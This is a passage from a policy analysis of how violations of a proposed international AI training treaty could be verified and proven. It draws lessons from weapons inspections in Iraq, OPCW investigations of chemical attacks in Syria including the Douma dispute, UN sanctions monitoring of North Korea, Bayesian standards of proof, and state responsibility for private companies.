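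Other discoveries took years. In 1991 Iraq declared only laboratory research on the nerve agent VX. According to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005), inspectors had evidence of a much larger effort by 1995, and the next year Iraq admitted that it had made 3.9 tonnes. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq then led inspectors to a chicken farm holding more than half a million pages of documents, which it said Kamel had hidden there.

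Iraq admitted making biological agents in July, a month before Kamel fled, and UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* attributes Iraq's admissions partly to evidence that inspectors had already gathered. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) therefore gives the inspectors too little credit when it attributes the exposure of most of the biological weapons programme to Kamel's chance defection. Still, even with the right to go anywhere, the inspectors had needed four years to get that far.

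Inspectors never managed to prove that Iraq's old weapons were gone. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq at first kept back two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons. It later said that it had secretly destroyed them in the summer of 1991. Because it had also destroyed many of the documents, inspectors could not check the quantities. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had no such weapons left and had suspended its programmes by 1996.

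Inspectors did much better at preventing new production. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq hid some forbidden missile projects in 1992 and 1993 but halted them once regular monitoring was fully working. Iraq resumed forbidden missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country.

UNMOVIC doubted that inspectors would again be given the right to go anywhere and inspect anything, which the Security Council had imposed on Iraq after its defeat. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face governments that are free to refuse such terms.

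### Spying through the inspection teams

UNSCOM borrowed most of its staff and much of its equipment from governments. In 1996, American technicians installed a system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad office. They hid antennas in the system to pick up Iraqi military communications, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In the *Post*'s own report, *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, Gellman (1999) wrote that UNSCOM neither knew of this operation nor benefited from it.

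In a separate operation, the United States helped UNSCOM intercept the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services. It gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts about weapons and kept the rest. In its defence, the administration said Iraq had used the same institutions to guard both its illicit weapons and its regime, according to the Arms Control Association.

That was true, but it also gave Iraq a reason to resist. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors who searched these places properly would have learned how to reach him. Coe and Vaynman find that nearly all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved such sites, and that senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

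When the Security Council created UNMOVIC, it tried to repair the damage by making the inspectors UN employees. UNMOVIC later concluded that an inspection agency must both be and appear completely independent.

### What a host may hide under ordinary treaties

Treaties that states join voluntarily allow "managed access", under which the host may shield secrets but must still help inspectors answer their question. During a challenge inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex allows the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. The host may also restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists, and may ask inspectors to choose a random share of the rooms instead of seeing them all. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way.

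The IAEA's Additional Protocol similarly allows restrictions to protect commercial secrets, safety, and information that could help someone build a bomb. These restrictions must not stop inspectors from obtaining credible assurance that a place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Managed access suits chemical inspections because the evidence is often separate from the secret. If the host covers a control panel with a sheet, an inspector can still take a wipe sample from the floor beneath it. In a data centre, the evidence is on the computers, so a host that could log them off could end the inspection. An AI treaty would have to omit logging off from the protective measures it allows.

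Random selection would transfer better. Suppose traces of a forbidden run remain on ten of a data centre's 200 server racks. Inspectors who choose 40 racks at random have a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten, and the host can keep the other 160 closed. Yes-or-no answers could work too. Software that both sides had checked could search the logs on site and report only whether any training run had exceeded the limit.

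Interviews usually depend on the inspected state's goodwill. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have a right to interview staff at a site, but officials of the inspected state are present and can object to questions they consider irrelevant. The IAEA's standard agreements don't oblige anyone to answer. Even a strong legal right may achieve little when witnesses are afraid. In November 2002, the Security Council gave UNMOVIC the right to question Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad for questioning. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's head, told the Council the following March that only ten of the 38 people asked for private interviews had accepted UNMOVIC's terms.

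### Samples and the chain of custody

Other governments will trust a sample only if nobody could have swapped or contaminated it. Inspectors keep a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the sample and when. They seal and number each container, and everyone who receives it checks the seal and signs. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may keep a portion of each sample, and at least two approved laboratories must analyse any sample that leaves the site. Laboratories also receive clean control samples. If one of these tests positive, the laboratory or the packaging may be contaminated.

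These precautions address an accusation that inspectors or laboratories faked a result, but not Iran's suggestion that saboteurs had planted uranium before the inspectors came.

The OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), a report by scientific advisers, explains that impurities and isotopes in a sample can help show how someone made and stored a chemical, which ingredients they used, and whether samples from two attacks are related. But chemical attacks are rare, so laboratories have few reference samples for comparison, and governments are reluctant to share sensitive data. Local emergency crews may also disturb the evidence before investigators arrive. The advisers recommend forensic training for those crews and more practice for laboratories. Few laboratories had taken part in an earlier attempt to add an optional trace sample to their regular tests.

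Tampering is easier to detect in digital evidence. A "hash" is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If the host and the inspectors both record the hash when they copy a file, either can later show that nobody has altered the copy. The hash cannot show that the file was genuine when it was copied, so inspectors would still have to compare it with power readings, chip counts and what staff told them.

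Splitting a digital sample is harder because of the need for secrecy. Anyone who steals a full copy of an AI model has the model itself, whereas a swab from a uranium plant has no value to a thief. The two sides could instead keep the copy in a jointly sealed room at the site and bring the analysts to it.

### When proof of compliance exposes a weakness

Coe and Vaynman believe that this conflict between checking and secrecy explains why arms control is so rare. Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the first state will keep to a deal if

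[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two states, which is therefore the most the monitor can offer as a reward for complying. G is how much better off a cheating state would be if it succeeded than if it were punished, and k is the cost of trying.

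Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success in each period, monitoring must catch at least 37.5% of the unfinished attempts. If that chance rises to 30%, monitoring must catch 71%. The faster a state can cheat, the more closely others have to watch it, which is a problem for a treaty on training runs that take days.

Closer monitoring also reveals more about the other state's weaknesses. Beyond some point, the monitoring state would gain more by using what it has learned to attack or start an arms race than by keeping the deal. Agreement is possible only if cheating can be deterred with less monitoring than that.

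Coe and Vaynman support this with cases from three periods. Between the world wars, governments limited battleships, which spies could easily see under construction, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material. In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. American negotiators later devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. This allowed both sides to accept inspections.

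Coe and Vaynman claim more about Iraq than the evidence supports. They write that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The trade-off explains why Iraq kept inspectors out of the palaces, but it does not explain well the false declarations of 1991, when Iraq was hiding real weapons. They themselves note that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

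They point out that a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying could in principle remove the trade-off. But both sides have to trust it, and UNSCOM was supposed to be such a body.

### The trade-off in AI monitoring

Daley applies the argument to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. To check that a run stayed within its declared size, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The monitor would also learn how quickly the other country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work.

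Even summaries can reveal a lot. The timing of a laboratory's reports might show how often it runs experiments, and an analyst could combine the reports with satellite pictures and data on hiring and power use to estimate when its next model will be ready. The monitored state also has to consider what better AI systems might later extract from the stored data. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argued that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier, because states can use the same information to gain a military advantage.

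Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict its data, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement would then use this doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which would increase the fear of spying. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system itself would separate the answer about compliance from all other information. The inspected state could check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley acknowledges that nobody knows whether the approach would work against a determined government.

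Daley's agreement lets development continue, but a moratorium would change which secrets matter. A laboratory's schedule for its next large model would lose most of its value if nobody may train one. Knowledge of efficient training methods would become more dangerous, because it could help a violator do more with a small hidden cluster. Inspectors who read training code would take that knowledge home. Weapons inspectors have faced the same problem. UNMOVIC published only a summary of its history of Iraq's programmes because the full version could have helped others build weapons.

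### What a training run leaves behind

A forbidden training run would leave several kinds of evidence, but the operator controls most of it.

| Evidence | What it could show | How an operator could defeat it | Who else might have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Which programs ran, when, and on how many chips | Delete or forge them | Cloud and network companies |
| Checkpoints and the finished model | That training took place, and what the model can do | Wipe the disks and smuggle out a copy | Anyone who received a copy |
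| Code and training data | The method and the intended scale | Delete them | Backup services, staff with their own copies |
| Power records | The most computation the site could have done | Generate power on site, or falsify the meter | The electricity company |
| Chips | The site's capacity | Move them | Manufacturers and sellers |
| Staff memory | The purpose of the work and who ordered it | Coach or threaten the staff | Former colleagues, relatives |

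A model is easy to carry away. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, and that about 20 tokens per parameter makes efficient use of computing power. A training run of 10^24 operations (FLOP) would then produce a model of roughly 90 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters would take up about 180 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. An operator can also make everything on encrypted disks unreadable in seconds by destroying the key, whereas the uranium at Iran's undeclared sites lasted for years.

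Power records are harder to erase when a separate company keeps them. Ten thousand H100s that draw 10 megawatts and run at half speed would need 56 hours and about 560 megawatt-hours to perform 10^24 FLOP. If the same site had used only 56 megawatt-hours in a month, it could have done at most a tenth of that computation, unless it had more efficient chips or another source of power. High consumption is much weaker evidence of a violation, because permitted inference also uses electricity.

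Inspectors might be able to trace the origins of a model they recover, somewhat as chemists can trace a chemical by its impurities. If someone has lightly retrained an older public model, most of its weights will still be close to the original's, so comparing the two would reveal the relationship. The comparison would not directly show how much computation the retraining took, which the MIRI draft limits.

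When AI agents do some of the work, their messages could also serve as evidence, but only if the operator has kept them and lets outsiders study them. A government suspected of breaking a treaty might not keep the messages or let outsiders see them.

Iraq's experience suggests a further danger, that a government might train a forbidden model, change its mind and delete everything. It could then neither show what the model had been nor prove that no copy survived. Supervised deletion would help a little, but inspectors can only watch the deletion of copies they are shown. The MIRI draft bans unsupervised destruction of AI chips but has no such rule for logs or models.

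A treaty could require declared sites to keep their logs for several years and send the secretariat a hash of them each day. The hashes would reveal nothing about the work, but an operator who later deleted or rewrote a log could not produce a file that matched its hash. An undeclared site would send no hashes, so inspectors would need to arrive before the operator deleted or rewrote its logs.

### What the MIRI draft lets inspectors examine

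Under the draft, inspectors from the technical body who review a declared training run may not remove data or electronic storage devices from the site. The host logs their access to the training data and takes precautions against copying. The technical body can request checkpoints, including the finished model, and can refuse permission for the run if the host doesn't show inspectors enough.

Scher and colleagues intend these limits to protect personal information, trade secrets and classified data. The limits seem sensible when the owner wants a run approved, because the owner loses if inspectors are left in doubt. The rules on checkpoints are less clear. Under one article, parties will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but another requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives. Unless the parties state that the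 first rule prevails, a company in France might have to assume that any checkpoint it handed over would reach both governments.

The draft's provisions for challenge inspections are much less detailed. They require inspectors to protect the host's secrets and pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but they do not mention a right to copy logs, image disks, remove a chip for testing or question people on site. In 1991 the UN obtained a written list of such rights before its first inspection. Without one, a host could admit the team on time and then dispute each step of the inspection.

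An AI treaty could borrow the chemical convention's structure and list both what inspectors may do and what the host may shield. For example, it could let inspectors make a sealed copy of every storage device in the building. The copies would stay there under joint guard until the two sides agreed on how to search them. This would preserve evidence immediately and postpone the argument about secrets, but it would not recover anything the operator had deleted during the 24 hours a host has to admit the team.

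### Checking a ban on research

The draft also bans or controls research that would make general AI systems much more capable, let developers train them outside monitored sites, or produce better AI chips. An inspector looking for such research may find only a few people with ordinary computers, so Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the researchers. American and Chinese officials would interview people who have worked on restricted topics or in neighbouring fields, and the technical body would track where they work. Auditors from the two countries would also work inside selected high-risk organisations.

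The number of people to interview is manageable if the group is defined narrowly. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. An official holding two interviews a week could see about 100 people a year, so 50 officials could interview all 5,000 annually. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and interviewing all of them in a year would take 700 officials, seven times the number of inspectors at the OPCW.

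Interviews should work much better against large projects than small ones. Suppose each participant has a 2% chance of giving the project away, on purpose or through a slip. If m people take part and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^m

The chance of exposure is 98% for a project of 200 people and 10% for one of five. If a government chooses loyal staff and coaches them until each has only a 0.2% chance of exposing the project, the figure for 200 people falls to 33%. The draft also lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, which would make it riskier to answer honestly. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

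Tracking careers requires less cooperation. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. If dozens of well-known AI researchers left their jobs and went silent, others would notice. But a state could recruit people who had never published, and many researchers would change jobs under a moratorium anyway. Scher and colleagues point to a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. A similar centre for AI researchers could reduce the temptation to join a secret project and the number of people to track.

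As an example of continuous government monitoring of private facilities, Scher and colleagues cite American regulators, who keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Those inspectors work for the host country's own government, but a Chinese auditor in a Californian laboratory, or an American one in Hangzhou, would be an official of a rival power. The host would have good reason to suspect spying after what happened to UNSCOM. Hosts would more readily accept auditors employed by the treaty body. These auditors would also need considerable skill, because the draft permits research on specific uses such as drug discovery, and a training improvement developed for a drug model might also work for a general one.

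The draft's most promising check is indirect. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. But a violator can develop the method in smaller runs. On the same assumptions as before, one legal cluster of 16 H100s could complete about 250 experiments of 10^21 FLOP in a year, and nobody would have to report them.

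Inspectors might therefore uncover a research programme with hundreds of staff, but they would have little chance of uncovering one run by a handful of loyal people. Scher and colleagues accept that small efforts on common hardware would be harder to find. If AI models can do more of the research, a project will need fewer people, and inspectors will have fewer witnesses to question.

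## Investigating a suspected violation and the standard of proof

An inspection rarely produces one item that settles a case. Investigators return with samples, photographs, witness statements and the suspected government's denial, and someone has to decide what the evidence shows as a whole. The investigations of chemical attacks in Syria's civil war provide the fullest record of this work. Investigators had to reach conclusions about a government that kept them out for years and was allied with a permanent member of the Security Council.

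### From "whether" to "who"

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Reports of chlorine attacks soon followed. Under the convention, the secretariat cannot open an investigation by itself (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025), and no member asked for a challenge inspection. In April 2014 the Director-General instead set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons. The mission had no authority to name those responsible.

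In 2015 the Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It concluded in 2017 that Syria was responsible for releasing sarin at Khan Shaykhun, where around 100 people reportedly died. Russia blocked the renewal of the mechanism's mandate that November.

Governments that wanted the work to continue turned to the OPCW's Conference, where every member state has one vote and none has a veto. According to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, their campaign grew out of a partnership that France launched in January 2018. The Director-General recalled in a speech (OPCW, 2025) that 65 states, a third of the membership, had requested a special session. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24, well above the required two-thirds, to have the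 secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria.

The secretariat formed the Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019. The team could investigate only cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and on which the joint mechanism had not reported. It identified 33 possible cases and chose nine to investigate first, based partly on the number of casualties and the chance of obtaining more evidence.

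An AI treaty that left every decision to a small council with vetoes would have no equivalent of that Conference vote. That route was also slow, and the team's first report appeared three years after the attacks it covered.

### Reaching conclusions without access

The team cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence. Until President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024, his government ignored the team's requests and refused it entry, so the team worked with what it could obtain abroad.

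Its first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Two involved sarin, and impurities in the samples closely matched those that Syria's production method would leave. The team knew of nobody else who made sarin that way. The samples also resembled those from an attack a few days later at Khan Shaykhun, a few kilometres away. The team named the airbases and the air force unit involved and ruled out theft by rebels or a rogue unit. It thought that such operations required orders from the top of the military but could not reconstruct the chain of command.

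The team has published five reports:

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Whom the team held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State |
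| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

Syria called the Saraqib finding "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. The Marea report makes it harder to believe that the team was simply working against Damascus. The team found that only Islamic State had the means and motive for the Marea attack, according to Arab News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Daesh for 2015 Syria attack*. Syria had itself blamed the group for mustard gas attacks.

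The OPCW's Kafr Zeita report (2026) describes the method in detail. Investigators began with competing explanations. Someone might have dropped a chlorine cylinder from the air or released the gas in some other way. Rebels might have released a chemical themselves and planted an old cylinder to incriminate the government, in which case the victims' symptoms would be real. It was also possible that nobody had used chemicals and that the victims and medical workers were acting. For each explanation, the team also considered whether a unit could have acted without orders.

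It then looked for evidence that would tell these apart. The OPCW had held the cylinder since 2017, and laboratories examined its paint, its brass valve and the corrosion inside it for signs that it had released chlorine. Experts simulated more than 40,000 trajectories to test how it could have landed where it did. The team reviewed over 15,600 files and 53 witness statements and consulted nine outside specialists, none of whom had worked on the incident before. It concluded that a government helicopter had dropped the cylinder, injuring 35 named people and affecting dozens more.

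Syria's new government gave the team documents in September 2025, the first cooperation the team had received from Damascus. Security and logistical problems still kept investigators from visiting Kafr Zeita, and their experts doubted that a visit so long after the attack would reveal much. The report came more than nine years after the attack.

The choice of witnesses can weaken such work. The team did not approach anyone it might put in danger, which was humane but probably excluded many people who still lived under the government's control. The attackers had left a steel cylinder behind, and this physical evidence could partly make up for the missing testimony. A suspected AI developer might leave no comparable evidence outside its own building.

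### What "reasonable grounds" means

Investigators also need a standard of proof, a rule for how strong evidence must be before they state a conclusion. The joint mechanism graded evidence as "overwhelming" (highly convincing), "substantial" (very solid) or "sufficient" (credible and reliable enough to support a finding). It rated its evidence on Khan Shaykhun as sufficient, the lowest grade, but still stated without qualification that Syria was responsible.

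The Investigation and Identification Team uses a single standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe". To meet it, the team needs enough reliable information, consistent with the rest of what it knows, for "an ordinarily prudent person" to reasonably believe that the suspect was involved. UN commissions of inquiry use the same standard.

The team has described this standard as consistent with those of criminal prosecutions, which is true only of a prosecution's early stages. Judges at the International Criminal Court issue an arrest warrant on reasonable grounds but convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. A finding by the team is therefore closer to an indictment than to a verdict, and the team points out that it cannot convict anyone or declare a state in non-compliance.

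The OPCW's Executive Council judged Syria's case. In July 2020 it voted 29 to 3, with nine abstentions, to demand that Syria declare its remaining chemical weapons and the places where it had made and stored those used at Ltamenah. Syria did not comply and lost its voting rights in 2021. *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the OPCW restored those rights after the change of government.

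Later discoveries supported the suspicion that Syria had hidden weapons. The Associated Press (2026) reported that inspectors with access to undeclared sites found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets in May 2026. The munitions show that Assad's government had given a false account of its arsenal, though they do not prove who carried out any particular attack.

### The Douma dispute

The most disputed of these findings concerns Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus where more than 40 people died on 7 April 2018. Investigators found two gas cylinders, one on a bed beneath a hole in the roof and the other on a balcony. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syria a week after the deaths. Russia and Syria accused rebels of staging the scene.

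In March 2019, the Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon in Douma. It had no autopsies and could not link the victims' symptoms to a specific chemical. In 2023, the identification team concluded that at least one helicopter of Syria's elite Tiger Forces had dropped two cylinders, killing 43 named people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

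Two OPCW inspectors had objected to the 2019 report. Ian Henderson studied the cylinders and judged that they had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. His assessment appeared online in May 2019. Brendan Whelan, the main author of the mission's first draft, complained that managers had removed important evidence.

Whelan's strongest point concerns German military toxicologists whom the mission consulted in June 2018. They thought the deaths did not fit chlorine, because the victims seemed to have collapsed almost at once, in piles, with heavy foaming at the mouth and nose. They also raised the possibility of a staged attack. The final report mentions neither their opinion nor the consultation. *'Highly Protected'* (Maté, 2026) quotes a legal submission in which the OPCW acknowledges that the toxicologists' information "was not included in the Final Report". Maté wrote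 the article for The Grayzone, an American website that has long disputed the OPCW's account.

In April 2019, weeks before Henderson's paper became public, Russia wrote to the OPCW with points about the cylinders much like his, according to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them* (2026), an article highly critical of the dissenters.

The OPCW gave its main answer in its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). Henderson had assisted the mission but was not a member of it, and he had not seen its witness interviews, its laboratory results or the work of three outside experts on the cylinders. He had also given confidential files to university professors without permission. Whelan never left the command post in Damascus because he lacked the training for field work. He had agreed in writing to the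 interim report and left the OPCW in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. The Director-General called the two men's conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong".

The OPCW censured Whelan, who appealed to the tribunal that hears employment disputes for many international organisations. The tribunal ruled that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000. The judges did not consider what had happened in Douma, although his supporters treated the ruling as vindication. Whelan (2026) himself denies that it was "an absolute win".

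The OPCW's reply is stronger against Henderson than against Whelan. Henderson, an engineer who had seen only part of the evidence, could easily have gone wrong. But the toxicologists were experts the mission had chosen to consult, and leaving them out of the report made an honest scientific disagreement look like concealment. The OPCW also told Henderson that his study concerned responsibility for the attack, which was outside the mission's mandate, although the mission had itself hired specialists in ballistics and metallurgy. Investigators can hardly say whether a cylinder was dropped from the air without implying who was responsible, since only the government and its allies had aircraft.

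A larger gap in the staging theory is that its supporters have not explained how more than 40 people died. Whelan's draft described a non-chemical incident as one possibility and did not rule out a chemical attack. A toxicologist consulted for the 2023 report found the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert assessed witnesses' accounts and did not address the foaming visible in videos. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that Syria told the OPCW an Israeli air strike had destroyed the cylinders, so nobody can re-examine them.

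On balance, the evidence seems to meet the standard of reasonable grounds, which does not require investigators to remove every doubt. The OPCW could have defended its conclusion better by publishing the toxicologists' opinion and explaining why it preferred other evidence. Investigators of AI treaty violations would probably disagree more often, because their methods are newer. Courts let judges publish dissents, and a treaty could let inspectors do the same, with secrets removed, so they need not leak their objections.

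### The UN panel on North Korea

The UN panel of experts on North Korea worked without access to the country. The Security Council created the panel in 2009 to monitor sanctions, and its eight experts normally reported twice a year. They used satellite images, ship-tracking signals, company registers and bank records, and they examined goods that other governments had seized.

In April 2024 members of the panel travelled to Ukraine to inspect debris from a missile that had hit Kharkiv. They identified it as North Korean, which meant that someone had broken the arms embargo, but they could not independently establish who had launched it or from where. Evidence found outside North Korea was enough to identify the weapon but not to trace fully how it had reached Ukraine.

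By then the panel had only days left, because Russia had vetoed its renewal on 28 March. Thirteen members of the Council had voted in favour and China had abstained. In October 2024, eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work. The team's first report, in May 2025, described military trade between North Korea and Russia.

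No permanent member can veto the new team's existence, and the team does not need Russian or Chinese experts to agree to its text. But all eleven states belong to one side of the dispute, so a government that doubts their account has no neutral institution to consult. The old panel's reports carried more weight partly because Russian and Chinese nationals had helped write them, though their involvement sometimes weakened the wording.

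Methods like these would work well for investigating AI chip smuggling, which leaves invoices and records of payments and shipments in several countries. They would be much less useful for showing what the chips computed after delivery.

### How much one alarm proves

A reliable alarm can be wrong most of the time if violations are rare. The following example uses invented numbers. Before any alarm, 2% of the sites under watch are violating the treaty. The monitoring system flags 90% of violators, but it also flags 5% of innocent sites. The chance that a flagged site is guilty follows from Bayes' rule:

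chance of guilt after an alarm = (p × d) / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the chance of a violation before the alarm, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The chance of a violation given the alarm is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27%.

At the same rates, 20 out of 1,000 sites are guilty, and the system flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 innocent sites, so only 18 of its 67 alarms are correct.

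If investigators apply a second, independent test with the same error rates to the 67 flagged sites, it will flag about 16 of the 18 guilty ones and only two or three of the 49 innocent ones. A site flagged by both tests has about an 87% chance of being guilty. If the second test doesn't flag a site, the chance that it is guilty falls to about 4%.

The answer depends heavily on how common violations were to begin with:

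| Chance of violation beforehand | After one alarm | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% | 85% |
| 2% | 27% | 87% | 99% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% | Over 99% |

Governments will disagree about the starting estimates in the left-hand column. If the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that a Chinese site is breaking the rules and Brazil thinks the chance is 0.1%, two alarms should leave the United States almost certain and Brazil still doubtful, and both can be reasonable. A secretariat could help by publishing the error rates of its tests, measured in trials on sites whose activities it knows. Each government could then combine the test results with its own starting estimate.

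The second alarm adds this much evidence only if its errors are independent of the first one's. A bitcoin mine runs day and night and needs a lot of cooling, so it could trigger both an electricity alarm and an infrared one. If half the innocent sites that trigger the first alarm also trigger the second, the chance of a violation after both alarms is only about 40%. Intelligence reports can share errors too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile germ-weapons laboratories rested mainly on one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying.

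Whether 27% or 87% is enough depends on what happens next. If H is the harm of acting against an innocent state and M is the harm of failing to act against a guilty one, action is worthwhile when the chance of guilt exceeds

H / (H + M)

If missing a violation would be nine times as bad as a needless inspection, an inspection is justified once the probability of a violation reaches 10%, and one alarm is enough. If bombing an innocent site would be nine times as bad as leaving a guilty one alone, the threshold for an attack is 90%, and two alarms fall just short. People who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction will set the harm of a missed violation (M) very high and accept weaker evidence. But an attack on a nuclear-armed state could also be catastrophic, which makes the harm of a mistaken attack (H) large too.

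An AI treaty would therefore do better with several standards of proof than with one. Credible suspicion could justify questions or a visit, reasonable grounds could justify a formal accusation and temporary limits on a site, and the use of force would need much stronger proof. The joint mechanism's three grades are a partial model, although nobody attached different consequences to them.

### Proving that a training run broke the limit

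To show that someone broke the MIRI draft's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, investigators would have to establish how much computation the suspect's chips performed and that it went into training a model. Chip counts and electricity records give only an upper limit on the computation. They can clear a suspect if that limit is below the threshold, but proving a violation requires evidence that the training run exceeded it.

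Complete logs would show how much computation a developer used to train a model. Without them, investigators might estimate the amount from a recovered model's size and abilities. Computation depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Investigators can easily count the parameters, but the model's file may not record how much text the developer used. The model's abilities may not show this either, because a very capable model might have had more training or better methods.

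This uncertainty matters near the limit. If investigators estimate 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and their estimates are within a factor of three of the truth about two-thirds of the time, there is only about a 74% chance that the run exceeded the limit of 10^24. They would need an estimate of about 6 × 10^24 to be 95% sure. A violator who stayed just above the limit could argue that the evidence was inconclusive.

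Other breaches are easier to prove. An inspector who finds 500 chips in an unregistered warehouse has proved a violation by counting them, regardless of what the chips computed. Moving chips without approval is similarly easy to prove. A treaty could also make it a breach to lose or destroy the required logs. The accused state would then have no incentive to wipe the disks if the penalty for doing so were as severe as the penalty for the run they recorded.

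### When a company broke the rules

A government accused of a forbidden run might reply that a private company had carried it out in secret. General international law would often support that defence. Under the customary rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for its own officials and agencies, and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but not for a company merely because the company is on its territory.

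A state's control over a private group is difficult to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and arming the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for their abuses, because it had not been shown to have effective control of the operations concerned. By the same reasoning, proof that a government had given an AI company subsidies and cheap electricity would not be enough to show that the company's training run was an act of the state.

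A treaty can replace this rule with a stricter one. Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for national activities in space even when private companies conduct them. If an AI treaty had the same rule, investigators would need to show only that the run took place under the party's jurisdiction, and would not have to find an order from a minister.

The drawback is that a government deceived by one of its own companies would be guilty of the same breach as one that had ordered the run, and might prefer to cover it up. A South Korean case from 2004 suggests a way to handle this. The government told the IAEA that scientists at a state laboratory had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium four years earlier without the government's knowledge. Because the laboratory belonged to the state, ignorance was no legal defence. The Board called the failure to report the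 work a matter of serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant, noting the small quantities and the country's cooperation.

An AI treaty could hold the state responsible in every case but reduce the consequences if it promptly reported the prohibited training run, handed over the evidence and prosecuted those involved. The leniency would have to end once inspectors were on their way, because otherwise a government about to be caught could blame a rogue company to reduce the consequences. Pakistan blamed A. Q. Khan alone for selling nuclear technology, pardoned him, and never let foreign investigators question him, so outsiders could not check how much the state had known.

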